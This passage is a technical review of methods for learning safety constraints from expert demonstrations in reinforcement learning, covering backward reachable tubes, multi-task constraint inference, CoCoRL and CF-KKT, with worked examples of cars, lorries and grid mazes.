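In the theory, the learner can pick any state and see what the expert would do there, instead of relying on a fixed set of recordings. On the toy map, this would show which cell is the hazard, because an expert placed on the short route would turn back just before it. With a human driver, it would require creating every combination of position and speed, including those a moment before a crash. More samples make the estimate of the set more accurate, but no number of them would reduce the set to a single constraint.

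### Failure and the point of no return

Even if an expert's demonstrations cover every safe state, they don't distinguish states where a failure has happened from states where it can no longer be avoided. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the collision. A careful driver never gets into that situation, so the recordings contain neither the collision nor any state less than 25 metres from the wall at that speed.

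In control theory, the failure set, $\mathcal{F}$, is the set of states in which the harm has already happened. The backward reachable tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, contains the failure set and every state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding it. For a car driving towards a wall at speed $v$ and distance $x$, with maximum deceleration $b$, the tube is the set of states with $x<v^2/(2b)$. Unlike the failure set, which depends only on where the wall is, the tube also depends on the car's brakes.

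Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an expert's behaviour cannot distinguish the two. Let $P(\pi)$ be any measure of how well a policy performs. One expert maximises $P(\pi)$ over the policies that never enter $\mathcal{F}$, and another maximises it over those that never enter $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$. Their lemma states that both problems have the same solutions. The proof takes two steps:

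1. A policy that enters the tube goes on to enter the failure set, because nothing it does from there can prevent it. So a policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube either.
2. The tube contains the failure set. So a policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set.

Both experts therefore choose from the same policies by the same measure, so they choose the same ones. No number of safe demonstrations can show which of the two sets the expert had in mind.

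The lemma needs a hard constraint, since an expert with a soft limit sometimes enters the failure set. Qadri and colleagues define the tube as the states from which nothing can prevent failure under the worst disturbance the model allows, such as the strongest gust of wind. In ordinary wind, a driver could cross the edge of this tube and still avoid failure. The first step of the proof therefore holds only for an expert who insists on being safe in the worst gust.

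Scobee and Sastry's early algorithm includes a simple version of the tube. When it forbids a state, it also forbids every action certain to lead there, then every action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, and so on until nothing changes. On the toy map, this adds no cells to the hazard because the agent can turn back anywhere. If the first cell of the short route were a slope that always carried the agent into the hazard, the algorithm would forbid that cell too.

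### What the ideal classifier marks

Qadri and colleagues' main theorem concerns the first round of training, before the learner has any constraint. For a perfect classifier that looks only at states, the learned cost is the logarithm of a ratio of occupancies:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_0}(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the learner's first policy. This cost carries the same information as the output of GAIL's classifier on a different scale, so an output of 0.75 there corresponds to a cost of $\log 3$, or 1.1, here. If the expert's share of time in a state falls to zero while the learner's doesn't, the cost becomes infinite.

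According to the theorem, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. Both policies maximise reward plus entropy, so they give some probability to every permitted option. The learner has no constraint yet, so it reaches every state. The expert never enters the failure set, so by the lemma it never enters the tube, but it reaches every state outside the tube. The ratio is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

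This requires the expert to visit every safe state with a probability above zero, and in practice often enough for each state to appear in the recordings. Under the likelihood model with $\beta=1$, an expert takes a safe route worth 10 less than its usual one about once in 22,000 trips. A set of 200 recordings will almost certainly miss that route, and an ideal classifier trained on them will give it the same infinite cost as a fatal crash. Without full coverage, the states with infinite cost are those that the learner visits and the expert doesn't, including the tube and any safe state missing from the recordings.

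Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee with one task. Demonstrations of several tasks together cover more states, which is the idea behind *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). The theorem still holds if the combined occupancy of these demonstrations covers every safe state.

### A test with a simulated car

Qadri and colleagues simulated a simple car to see how closely a real classifier matches the tube. The car's state consists of two coordinates and a heading, and it has to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Without control input, it moves forward at a speed of 0.6. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. A less agile version has a limit of 0.7 for both. A disturbance can push either version at up to 0.6 along each coordinate.

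These numbers explain why the two cars have different tubes. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, so it still backs away at 0.3 against the strongest push. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the same push carries it towards the obstacle at 0.5. It has to turn away early enough to avoid a collision.

For each car, they trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. A learner that was given no information about the obstacle then inferred a constraint from the demonstrations. Separately, they computed the true tube with a numerical solver on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid (8 million points). The solver needs the failure set and a model of the car's motion, neither of which the classifier receives.

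The learned constraints looked similar to the computed tubes, and both were larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy scores averaged over three training runs. Their chart's caption gives the true failure set as the reference, but the text presents the scores as evidence about the tube, so the visual match is clearer evidence. The researchers attribute the errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have helped, but each round of training requires a new policy for every task.

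This is a single three-dimensional system, chosen because a solver can handle it. The result confirms that the theory describes a real effect, but it doesn't show how good the approximation would be for a robot with dozens of joints. It also helps explain why researchers often mistake the learned constraint for the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, for which the two sets are almost the same.

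A real network never outputs infinity, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Qadri and colleagues used 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, which applies their theorem, used 0.6 for two simulated systems, 0.4 for a third and 0.3 for a fourth. The right value is hard to determine without the true tube for comparison.

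The second study builds a safety filter that corrects another controller's actions as little as possible. The filter needs the tube rather than the failure set, because a filter that stepped in only at the moment of collision would be useless. The method uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains the filter on these labels. These filters performed about as well as filters trained on the true labels. The researchers warn that if the expert strays from the known controller for reasons other than safety, the learned set becomes too large.

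### Moving the constraint to another machine

One reason to learn a constraint is to reuse it in other tasks. If only the reward changes, a hard constraint transfers fairly well. Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function in the consistent set keeps the agent away from forbidden actions that earn more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old and the new task. They tested this in four grid worlds by raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the probability of a random move from 5% to 10%. The cost of policies trained with the learned cost functions fell to zero, while policies trained with learned corrections to the reward were unsafe.

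A different problem arises when the learned constraint is used to train another machine. Suppose the demonstrations come from a lorry that can slow down by only 4 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 50 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids driving at that speed within 50 metres of the wall. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 25 metres, but if it trains against the lorry's constraint it must still stay 50 metres away at that speed, which is safe but needlessly slow. In a narrow street, the lorry's constraint may leave the car with no permitted route, and Qadri and colleagues note that the training problem then has no solution.

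A constraint learned from an agile machine can in principle be used to train a clumsier one without loss. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint from a perfectly agile machine equals the failure set, so by the lemma a clumsier machine that trains against it ends up with the right policy. A constraint from a moderately agile machine also works, although they argue that it would make a clumsy one too cautious. The lorry has to stay 50 metres away in any case, so the car's limit of 25 metres never restricts it further. More generally, with the same dynamics, weaker controls can only enlarge the tube, so a policy that keeps the clumsier machine out of its own tube also keeps it out of the more agile machine's tube.

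The lorry does need a newly trained policy that plans ahead. When the lorry is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it is outside the car's tube but can no longer stop. A filter that only checked whether the lorry was in the car's tube would let it crash.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the lorry, this gives the car's 25 metres, since the car's tube lies inside the lorry's. The method therefore helps little unless one of the machines is very agile or the machines have different weaknesses, such as poor brakes on one and poor steering on another. Another suggestion is to give the classifier only features that don't depend on the machine, much as Anwar and colleagues did with horizontal position.

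Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which makes planning easier but is tied to one system, and the failure set to a reward function, which is easier to transfer to other systems. They suggest that the tube's dependence on one system could also speed up policy search on that system, because the learner has to search only the policies that satisfy the constraint. By their own lemma, however, the policies that avoid the tube are exactly those that avoid the failure set, so using the tube doesn't reduce the number of candidates.

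A more convincing reason is that the warning comes earlier. If the lorry starts braking slightly too late, it hits the wall almost five seconds after the mistake, which is nearly 50 steps at ten decisions per second. An agent that receives a cost only for the collision has to work out which of those steps caused it. With the tube as its constraint, it receives the cost as soon as the collision becomes unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues did not measure how much training time this saves.

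## Do demonstrations of several tasks narrow the answer down?

Recordings of a single trip left 7,168 possible constraints on the toy map with ten dead ends, but recordings of other trips can rule out most of them. Suppose the hazard is the second of the three cells on the short route, the cost limit is 0, and the expert gets two more tasks. In one, the goal is the first cell of the short route, and the expert walks straight in, so that cell must be safe. In the other, the goal is the third cell. The direct way there takes 3 steps and is worth 7, but the expert takes the detour and enters from the far end, which takes 8 steps and is worth 2. The third cell must therefore be safe too, so only the second cell can explain the expert's detours. A trip to each safe dead end would show that those cells are safe as well.

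Each new goal makes different shortcuts useful. The cells that the expert uses can be removed from the constraint, and the useful ones that it avoids become more likely to be forbidden. This works only if the constraint stays the same across tasks, as when a kitchen robot must not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The robot must also stay the same, because the learned constraint includes the states from which that robot can no longer avoid harm.

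*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this idea early on. Its method searches for trajectories that do better than the demonstrations, treats those trajectories as unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that explains the demonstrations of all the tasks. The method needs a model of how the system moves.

### One constraint for many policies

Konwoo Kim, Gokul Swamy and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They start with a single task and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of possible cost functions:

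$$\min_\pi\ J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]\le 0 .$$

The policy should earn as much reward as possible while being at least as safe as the expert under every cost function in the class. Adding a Lagrange multiplier turns this problem into the game between cost function, multiplier and policy that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. Like the single-task methods described earlier, this approach tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

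With $K$ tasks, the game becomes

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_E^k)-J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\Big].$$

Each task has its own reward $r_k$, expert $\pi_E^k$, policy $\pi_k$ and multiplier $\lambda_k$, but they all share the cost function $c$. A cost on a harmless cell now counts against $c$ if even one of the experts uses that cell. Training works as follows:

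1. Discard every cost function that would put any of the experts over a limit of 0.
2. For each task, train a policy to collect reward within that limit under the current cost function.
3. Choose the cost function that best separates all the policies trained so far from the experts, with a regulariser that prevents abrupt changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the cost function that does best on held-out data.

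Costs range from −1 to 1 here, so a limit of 0 applies to an average and does not rule out every violation.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, at least one round produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and has almost no more true cost. This holds if the true cost function is in the class of cost functions being considered and the expert is safe, though the expert needn't be the best safe policy.

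Guarantees for new tasks require stronger conditions. One result shows that demonstrations can determine the true cost function up to its scale, but it requires as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, which means 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four actions. Each expert must be optimal and must have given up reward because of the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions too demanding for a realistic problem.

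The other result asks only for good behaviour on average over tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. Let $T$ be the length of a task, $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of candidate cost functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. With the constants from the proof, the number of tasks must be at least

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{(2T)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}.$$

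After enough rounds of training, the average extra cost is then at most $3\varepsilon T$ and the average loss of reward at most $2\varepsilon T$. For tasks of 10 steps, 1,000 candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires about 210,000 tasks, and the guarantee still allows an average extra cost of 3 per task. The theorem therefore explains why more tasks help, but it is little help in judging whether ten are enough.

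### Ten goals in one maze

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goal cells in the rightmost column, and the experts knew where the walls were. The learner was given the experts' recordings and the rewards but was not told about the walls.

Kim and colleagues print the learned constraints as maps of 100 cells, 36 of which are wall. None of the maps misses a wall cell, but they differ greatly in how many free cells they forbid:

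| Constraint learned from | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goal cells marked as wall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten tasks separately, then averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten tasks separately, keeping the highest cost for each cell | 33 | 10 |
| Ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

Training ten constraints separately doesn't help because each one forbids most of the cells its own expert had no reason to visit. Taking the highest of the ten costs for each cell keeps all of these mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not try forbidding only the cells that all ten constraints forbid.

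The policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, although the map took longer to become accurate. A planner chose the route from cell to cell and ready-made controllers moved the robot in each direction, which made the task easier. The researchers tested the policies on the ten goals from training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the constraint works for a new goal.

In two single-task experiments, the same robot had to obey a speed limit in one and stay on one side of a line in the other. The learner recovered both limits almost exactly from 20 recordings each, but only because the researchers restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of the robot's speed or position. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact limit, but its policy still got more reward than the noisy expert and was equally safe.

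### Mixing behaviours that are known to be safe

Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. Recordings of ordinary traffic don't include this, since drivers have different destinations and some care more about speed than others. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes CoCoRL, a method that needs neither the cost nor the experts' rewards. It relies only on the fact that all the experts stayed within the limits, and doesn't try to infer why an expert avoided something.

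CoCoRL describes behaviour by a list of features $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, such as whether the car is speeding. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, $c(s,a)=\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\phi$. A policy's expected cost then depends only on its expected feature totals:

$$J_c(\pi)=\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi),\qquad \mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

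Suppose two safe experts have feature totals $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, so that $\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}_1\le d$ and $\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}_2\le d$. For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, a policy with the totals $w\mathbf{f}_1+(1-w)\mathbf{f}_2$ has the expected cost

$$w\,\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}_1+(1-w)\,\phi\cdot\mathbf{f}_2\ \le\ w\,d+(1-w)\,d\ =\ d .$$

The policy is therefore safe too, whatever $\phi$ and $d$ are. The same argument works for any number of experts and limits. A policy is safe if its totals lie in the convex hull of the experts' totals (the smallest convex shape that contains them all).

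For example, let the features be minutes of tailgating and minutes of speeding per trip. If one safe driver has totals of (0.2, 0.8) and another has (0.6, 0.1), their midpoint, (0.4, 0.45), must also be safe. If the hidden rule is that the two totals may not add up to more than 1 minute, the drivers' sums are 1 and 0.7 and the midpoint's is 0.85, all within the limit.

To optimise a new reward, CoCoRL turns each side of the hull into a cost function with a limit and hands the result to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose a third safe driver has totals of (0.1, 0.1). Writing $x$ for tailgating and $y$ for speeding, the hull is a triangle with the sides

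$$0.7x+0.4y\le 0.46,\qquad 0.7x-0.1y\ge 0.06,\qquad y\ge 0.1 .$$

The last condition requires the agent to speed for at least 0.1 minutes per trip. This absurd requirement arises because the learner has no information that speeding is bad. If the second feature were headlight use, too little of it could be dangerous. A designer who knows that every feature is harmful could also treat as safe any policy whose feature values are all no higher than those of some policy in the hull.

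The triangle covers 35% of the region that the hidden rule allows. If a new reward gives 2 points per minute of tailgating and 1 per minute of speeding, because both save time, the best policy in the triangle copies the second driver and earns 1.3 points. The best safe policy tailgates for a minute, never speeds, and earns 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can certify a policy outside the hull as safe without further assumptions, because each such policy violates some constraint that fits all the demonstrations.

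More demonstrations enlarge the hull, but the number needed grows quickly as features are added. If the experts are optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the features, the hull eventually contains a best safe policy for almost every new reward from the same source. The published bound depends on how many corners the true safe region has. Four features with separate limits give a box with 16 corners, and the bound is then about 1,800 experts for a 95% chance of losing no reward. Ten features give 1,024 corners and a bound of about 200,000 experts.

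The experts' feature totals also have to be estimated from recordings. With 200 experts, four limits and $\gamma=0.9$, about 48,000 recordings per expert are needed to keep the error in cost below 0.1 with 95% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The formula in the paper gives only about 19,000, but its proof omits a square from the inequality. Recording either number of trips by one driver would be impractical. If every recording stayed within the limits, the totals don't need to be estimated, because each recording can serve as a corner of the hull.

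### How CoCoRL performed

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals, 10 restricted cells and four hidden limits on visits to those cells, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies remained safe when the goals changed and when the agent's moves became more predictable.

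Replaying the best demonstrated policy did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the effects of the agent's actions changed, and then it became unsafe. A copied policy repeats the expert's actions even if they now lead somewhere else, whereas CoCoRL limits the time the agent actually spends in each cell.

Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which learn a penalty and add it to the new reward, were unsafe, including one that knew the experts' rewards. Lindner and colleagues use a small example to show that a single penalty may be unable to explain two tasks. An agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy splits its time evenly. A task that rewards both actions equally requires equal penalties, but a task that gives 1 more reward for the second action requires the penalty on that action to be 1 higher. Kim and colleagues avoid this conflict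 by giving each task its own multiplier. Fixing the multiplier at 1, as Hugessen and colleagues do, therefore doesn't work for several tasks.

The second test used a simulated four-way intersection where synthetic drivers had different destinations and preferences. Hidden constraints limited speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards, and its policies were safe in every setting. It drove straight on safely after learning from left and right turns, and stayed safe among aggressive drivers after learning among defensive ones. The penalty-based method mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward.

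These results depend on choices that made the problem easier. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car used a fallback controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. More importantly, the researchers gave CoCoRL only four features, one for each hidden limit. Anyone who can list and measure these four kinds of harm already has most of the cost function and lacks only the weights and limits. The true limits were also lenient, allowing collisions in up to 5% of steps.

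Kim and colleagues argue that CoCoRL can only replay what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task. This is correct if the features describe behaviour completely, as they did on the grids. But at the intersection, the car could drive straight on because its destination was not one of the features. A short list of features gives the learner more freedom, but the guarantee fails if the list omits a kind of harm.

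### Experts who differ

Pooling demonstrations is dangerous if the experts obey different rules. If lorries must keep 40 metres from the vehicle in front and cars only 20, a constraint that fits both sets of recordings lets a lorry follow at 20. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, presents a method that takes unlabelled recordings from several types of expert and learns a separate constraint for each type.

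The method repeats three steps. First, a density model estimates how often each type takes each action in each state, and assigns each recording to the type under which that recording is most likely. Next, a classifier for each type learns a constraint from that type's recordings, much as in ICRL. Finally, the method trains a policy for each type under its constraint, with an extra reward for behaviour typical of that type.

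The sorting uses whole recordings because different experts often behave alike at any one moment. If each step is only 1.5 times as likely for a car as for a lorry, 20 such steps together are more than 3,000 times as likely.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, each with two types of expert that moved in opposite directions and had opposite limits on their position. The table gives the share of test runs with a violation, for one type and then the other.

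| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL with one constraint for everyone | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Separate constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints reduced the average violation rate from 75% to 17%, which is still high given that the experts never broke their limits. The method also recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the recordings in the first round. In a preliminary test based on real highway data, it separated cars that kept at least 20 metres away from cars that kept at least 40, and its policies mostly kept to those distances. But experts who drive in opposite directions are easy to tell apart, and real drivers may not be. Splitting the recordings also loses the main benefit of pooling them, because each constraint is again learned from one type of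 expert with one aim.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) consider experts who share hard constraints but have different preferences. Their method has no information about these preferences or about which expert made which recording. It estimates how likely each recording is to come from each type of expert, then uses these likelihoods to update its estimate of each type's preferences. It then adds forbidden cells with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's, and repeats the whole cycle several times.

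The test used a small grid and 20 demonstrations, half from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither was allowed to enter water. On a 5-by-5 grid, the learned constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for ICRL. For a map that marks each cell as forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell in 25.

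Separating the experts seems to have contributed little to this. When Shah and colleagues made their method treat all the experts as a single type, the average error was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The advantage over the older methods may come from learning the reward instead of taking it as given. The method still forbade some harmless cells that neither expert had visited. The user has to specify the number of types in advance, and the method cannot learn soft constraints.

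### A stronger guarantee leaves less freedom

Suppose no expert on the toy map has ever entered a certain dead end, and a new task puts the goal there. If the features record the time spent in each cell, CoCoRL will keep the agent out, because no mixture of the demonstrations includes that cell. The agent will then fail at a task it could have done safely if the dead end is harmless. Kim and colleagues' method may let the agent in, since no expert ever gave up reward to avoid the dead end. The agent could then walk into a hazard, and a guarantee that holds on average over tasks doesn't prevent this.

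Which mistake is worse depends on the harm each could cause. A warehouse robot that refuses too many routes wastes time, while a surgical robot that tries an unfamiliar movement may injure someone. A designer can relax CoCoRL's restriction by supplying knowledge, such as that less speeding is never more dangerous. The guarantee then holds as long as that knowledge is correct. For the dead end, a demonstration of that one task would supply the missing knowledge of whether an expert would go in.

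## Where can the classifier get examples of unsafe behaviour?

Demonstrations of more tasks give the learner more examples of safe behaviour, but a classifier also needs examples of unsafe behaviour. Most of the methods described so far take these from the learner's own trajectories. Those trajectories are mostly harmless, and collecting them requires letting a partly trained agent act in the environment.

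ICRL is based on the inference that any behaviour that outperforms a perfect expert's must break a rule. The learner can use this inference to get better examples, working out what unsafe trajectories look like without anyone carrying them out. Alternatively, somebody can supply a few recordings of bad behaviour, but this changes the problem because the learner then has more than safe demonstrations.

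### Sampling trajectories that beat the expert

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the system moves, the limits on its controls, the start and the goal, and the measure the expert uses to judge a trajectory, such as its length. If the measure is length, any trajectory counts as unsafe if it is shorter than the demonstration and the system could follow it from the same start to the same goal within its control limits.

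Hit-and-run sampling can find trajectories that beat the demonstration. A trajectory with 20 steps and two coordinates per step is a list of 40 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 40-dimensional space. The trajectories that beat the demonstration form a region of that space. The sampler starts at a point in the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it inside, and repeats. Eventually it covers the region evenly, though this takes longer if the region has an irregular shape.

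A trajectory that is better than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its steps is unsafe. If any of five cells could be unsafe, this rules out only one of the 32 possible labellings, the one in which all five are safe. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and resample a short stretch. If changing a single state makes the trajectory shorter, the new state must be unsafe.

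An integer program then combines the evidence. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a variable $o(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every demonstration $\tau_E$ and every better trajectory $\tau'$ adds a condition:

$$\sum_{z\in\tau_E}o(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\tau'}o(z)\ge 1 .$$

For the three cells of the short route on the toy map, the second condition is $o_1+o_2+o_3\ge1$, which has the seven solutions counted earlier. Safe trips to the first and third cells add the constraints $o_1=0$ and $o_3=0$, so $o_2$ must be 1.

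To find which cells are certainly unsafe, the method sets each cell to safe in turn and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the cell must be unsafe. This output is more cautious than a classifier's because it separates labels that the demonstrations prove from labels that are only consistent with them. A user who needs one complete labelling can add a preference, for example that neighbouring cells tend to have the same label, but the demonstrations then no longer prove the result.

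Chou and colleagues show how much the inferred trajectories help on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possible forbidden sets. Adding the shorter trajectories that the expert did not take reduced that number to three. No further task could have distinguished between those three, because any shortcut through one of the two uncertain cells also passed through another cell that could have made it unsafe.

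### Which unsafe states can be learned at all?

That example reflects a general limit. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one step, every state the learner can identify with certainty as unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region. The learner can identify a particular state in a better trajectory as unsafe only if all the others are known to be safe. The state before it is therefore safe, and the unsafe state is at most one step away. In continuous time, the learner can identify only unsafe states on the edge itself.

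If a robot moves up to 10 centimetres per step around a round pillar one metre across, the learner can be certain about at most the outer 10 centimetres of the pillar, or 36% of its area. A complete ring of that width would still be enough to keep the robot out, because no single step from outside the pillar can take it past the ring.

But the ring is rarely complete. If the expert judges routes by length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative and so provides no evidence. Along the middle of a long wall, every shortcut has several states inside the wall, so the learner can't tell which of them are unsafe. Evidence can also be missing when a system's movement is very restricted, because it may have no other way to get from one recorded state to the next.

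The argument also requires a nearly perfect expert. If a driver's route may be 10% longer than necessary, a route 5% shorter than the driver's may still be safe. In a test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% better than the person's. For smaller improvements, they reduced that confidence steadily to zero. The learned map had larger errors than in any of their other experiments.

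The grid restricts the method to simple constraints, because ten divisions along each of six dimensions give a million cells. When the right quantity is available as a feature, the method needs very little data. It recovered a limit on the slope exactly from one demonstration on hilly ground. As with CoCoRL, though, the designer had to know which feature mattered.

### Better trajectories from a learned model

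Methods that use neural networks can work without a grid or a known model of movement. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, which searches a fixed set of recordings for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. The agent doesn't have to explore, but somebody must already have recorded behaviour that may break the constraint.

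Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate that behaviour in a model instead. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), works as follows:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations to predict the next state, and another to predict how much reward the expert will still collect from each state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 recorded steps and make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the expert's actions.
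3. Run each version through the learned model. Its score is the reward over the 24 steps plus the predicted future reward from the state where it ends.
4. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model, and train the constraint network to reject them.

On the toy map, with a stretch of four steps, the short route reaches the goal and scores 6. The expert's first four steps earn a reward of −4, and the rest of the detour is worth 7, so the expert scores 3. The learner therefore keeps the short route as an example of unsafe behaviour.

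Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher score implies a violation if the expert is perfect, the model is exact, and the predicted future reward is what the best permitted behaviour would earn. If the altered actions were permitted, the agent could follow them, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more than the expert, which is impossible if the expert is perfect. In practice, both networks learn only from the expert's steps, but the altered versions are meant to leave the expert's path. The changes are also large. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so if the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the altered values end up at one of the two extremes.

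The selected versions were still mostly unsafe. Across five simulated robots, 92% to 100% of them contained a real violation, and 75% to 100% of their individual states were violations. The share of unsafe states matters because training raises the average constraint value over all 24 steps, while the proof guarantees only one bad step. When the hidden limit was on position, no version broke it at the first step but 83% did at the last, which is why the method needs long stretches. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the rejected versions broke the limits. With noise this large, they may have done so often, so these figures don't show how much selecting by score contributes.

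### Placing the boundary

Invented bad examples don't show where the boundary lies, so CF-KKT also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution of a constrained problem. Suppose a driver stays at exactly 50 kilometres per hour although going faster would earn more. The KKT conditions then imply that a constraint is active at 50 and that it tightens as speed increases. The constraint network $\hat c$ gives a value of at most 0 to permitted steps and a positive value to forbidden ones. Apart from a term for the system's movement, the condition at each expert step is

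$$\nabla r(s,a)=\lambda\,\nabla\hat c(s,a),\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,\hat c(s,a)=0 .$$

If the expert could gain reward from a small change but doesn't make it, $\lambda$ must be positive and the step must lie on the boundary, where $\hat c=0$. Otherwise, $\lambda$ can be zero. The full conditions also link each step to the next, but training with those links was numerically unstable, so CF-KKT treats each step separately.

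Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together. They measured how well the network ranked unsafe states above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the invented examples, the average was 0.78, but the network rejected every step in the test data. With only the KKT conditions, the average was 0.56, little better than chance, and the network was usually too permissive. With both, the average was 0.75, and the network accepted a share of steps much closer to the true share.

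Each method's score in four two-dimensional mazes was the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, divided by the total area that the two covered together. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43, even though ICSDICE had extra recordings. Every method had to mark 15% of each maze as forbidden, so the score reflects the shape and position of the learned area but not whether the method could judge its size. A planner spent an average of 7.5% of its steps in forbidden areas with CF-KKT's maps, 18% with ICSDICE's and 2.8% with the true maps.

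The robot tasks were harder. The table gives the number of steps with a violation in an episode of 1,000, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 ± 117.0 | 2.8 ± 0.9 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 ± 56.1 | 15.3 ± 4.2 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 ± 26.6 | 17.6 ± 21.2 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 ± 58.9 | 54.3 ± 48.9 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 ± 106.9 | 74.3 ± 56.3 |

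CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five robots and more reward on two of them. It is still far from enforcing a hard constraint, since the walker broke its speed limit for 7% of the episode.

The phrase "without unsafe data" in the title applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's 200,000 suboptimal steps for every method, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected. A designer with only safe demonstrations would need another way to train the policy.

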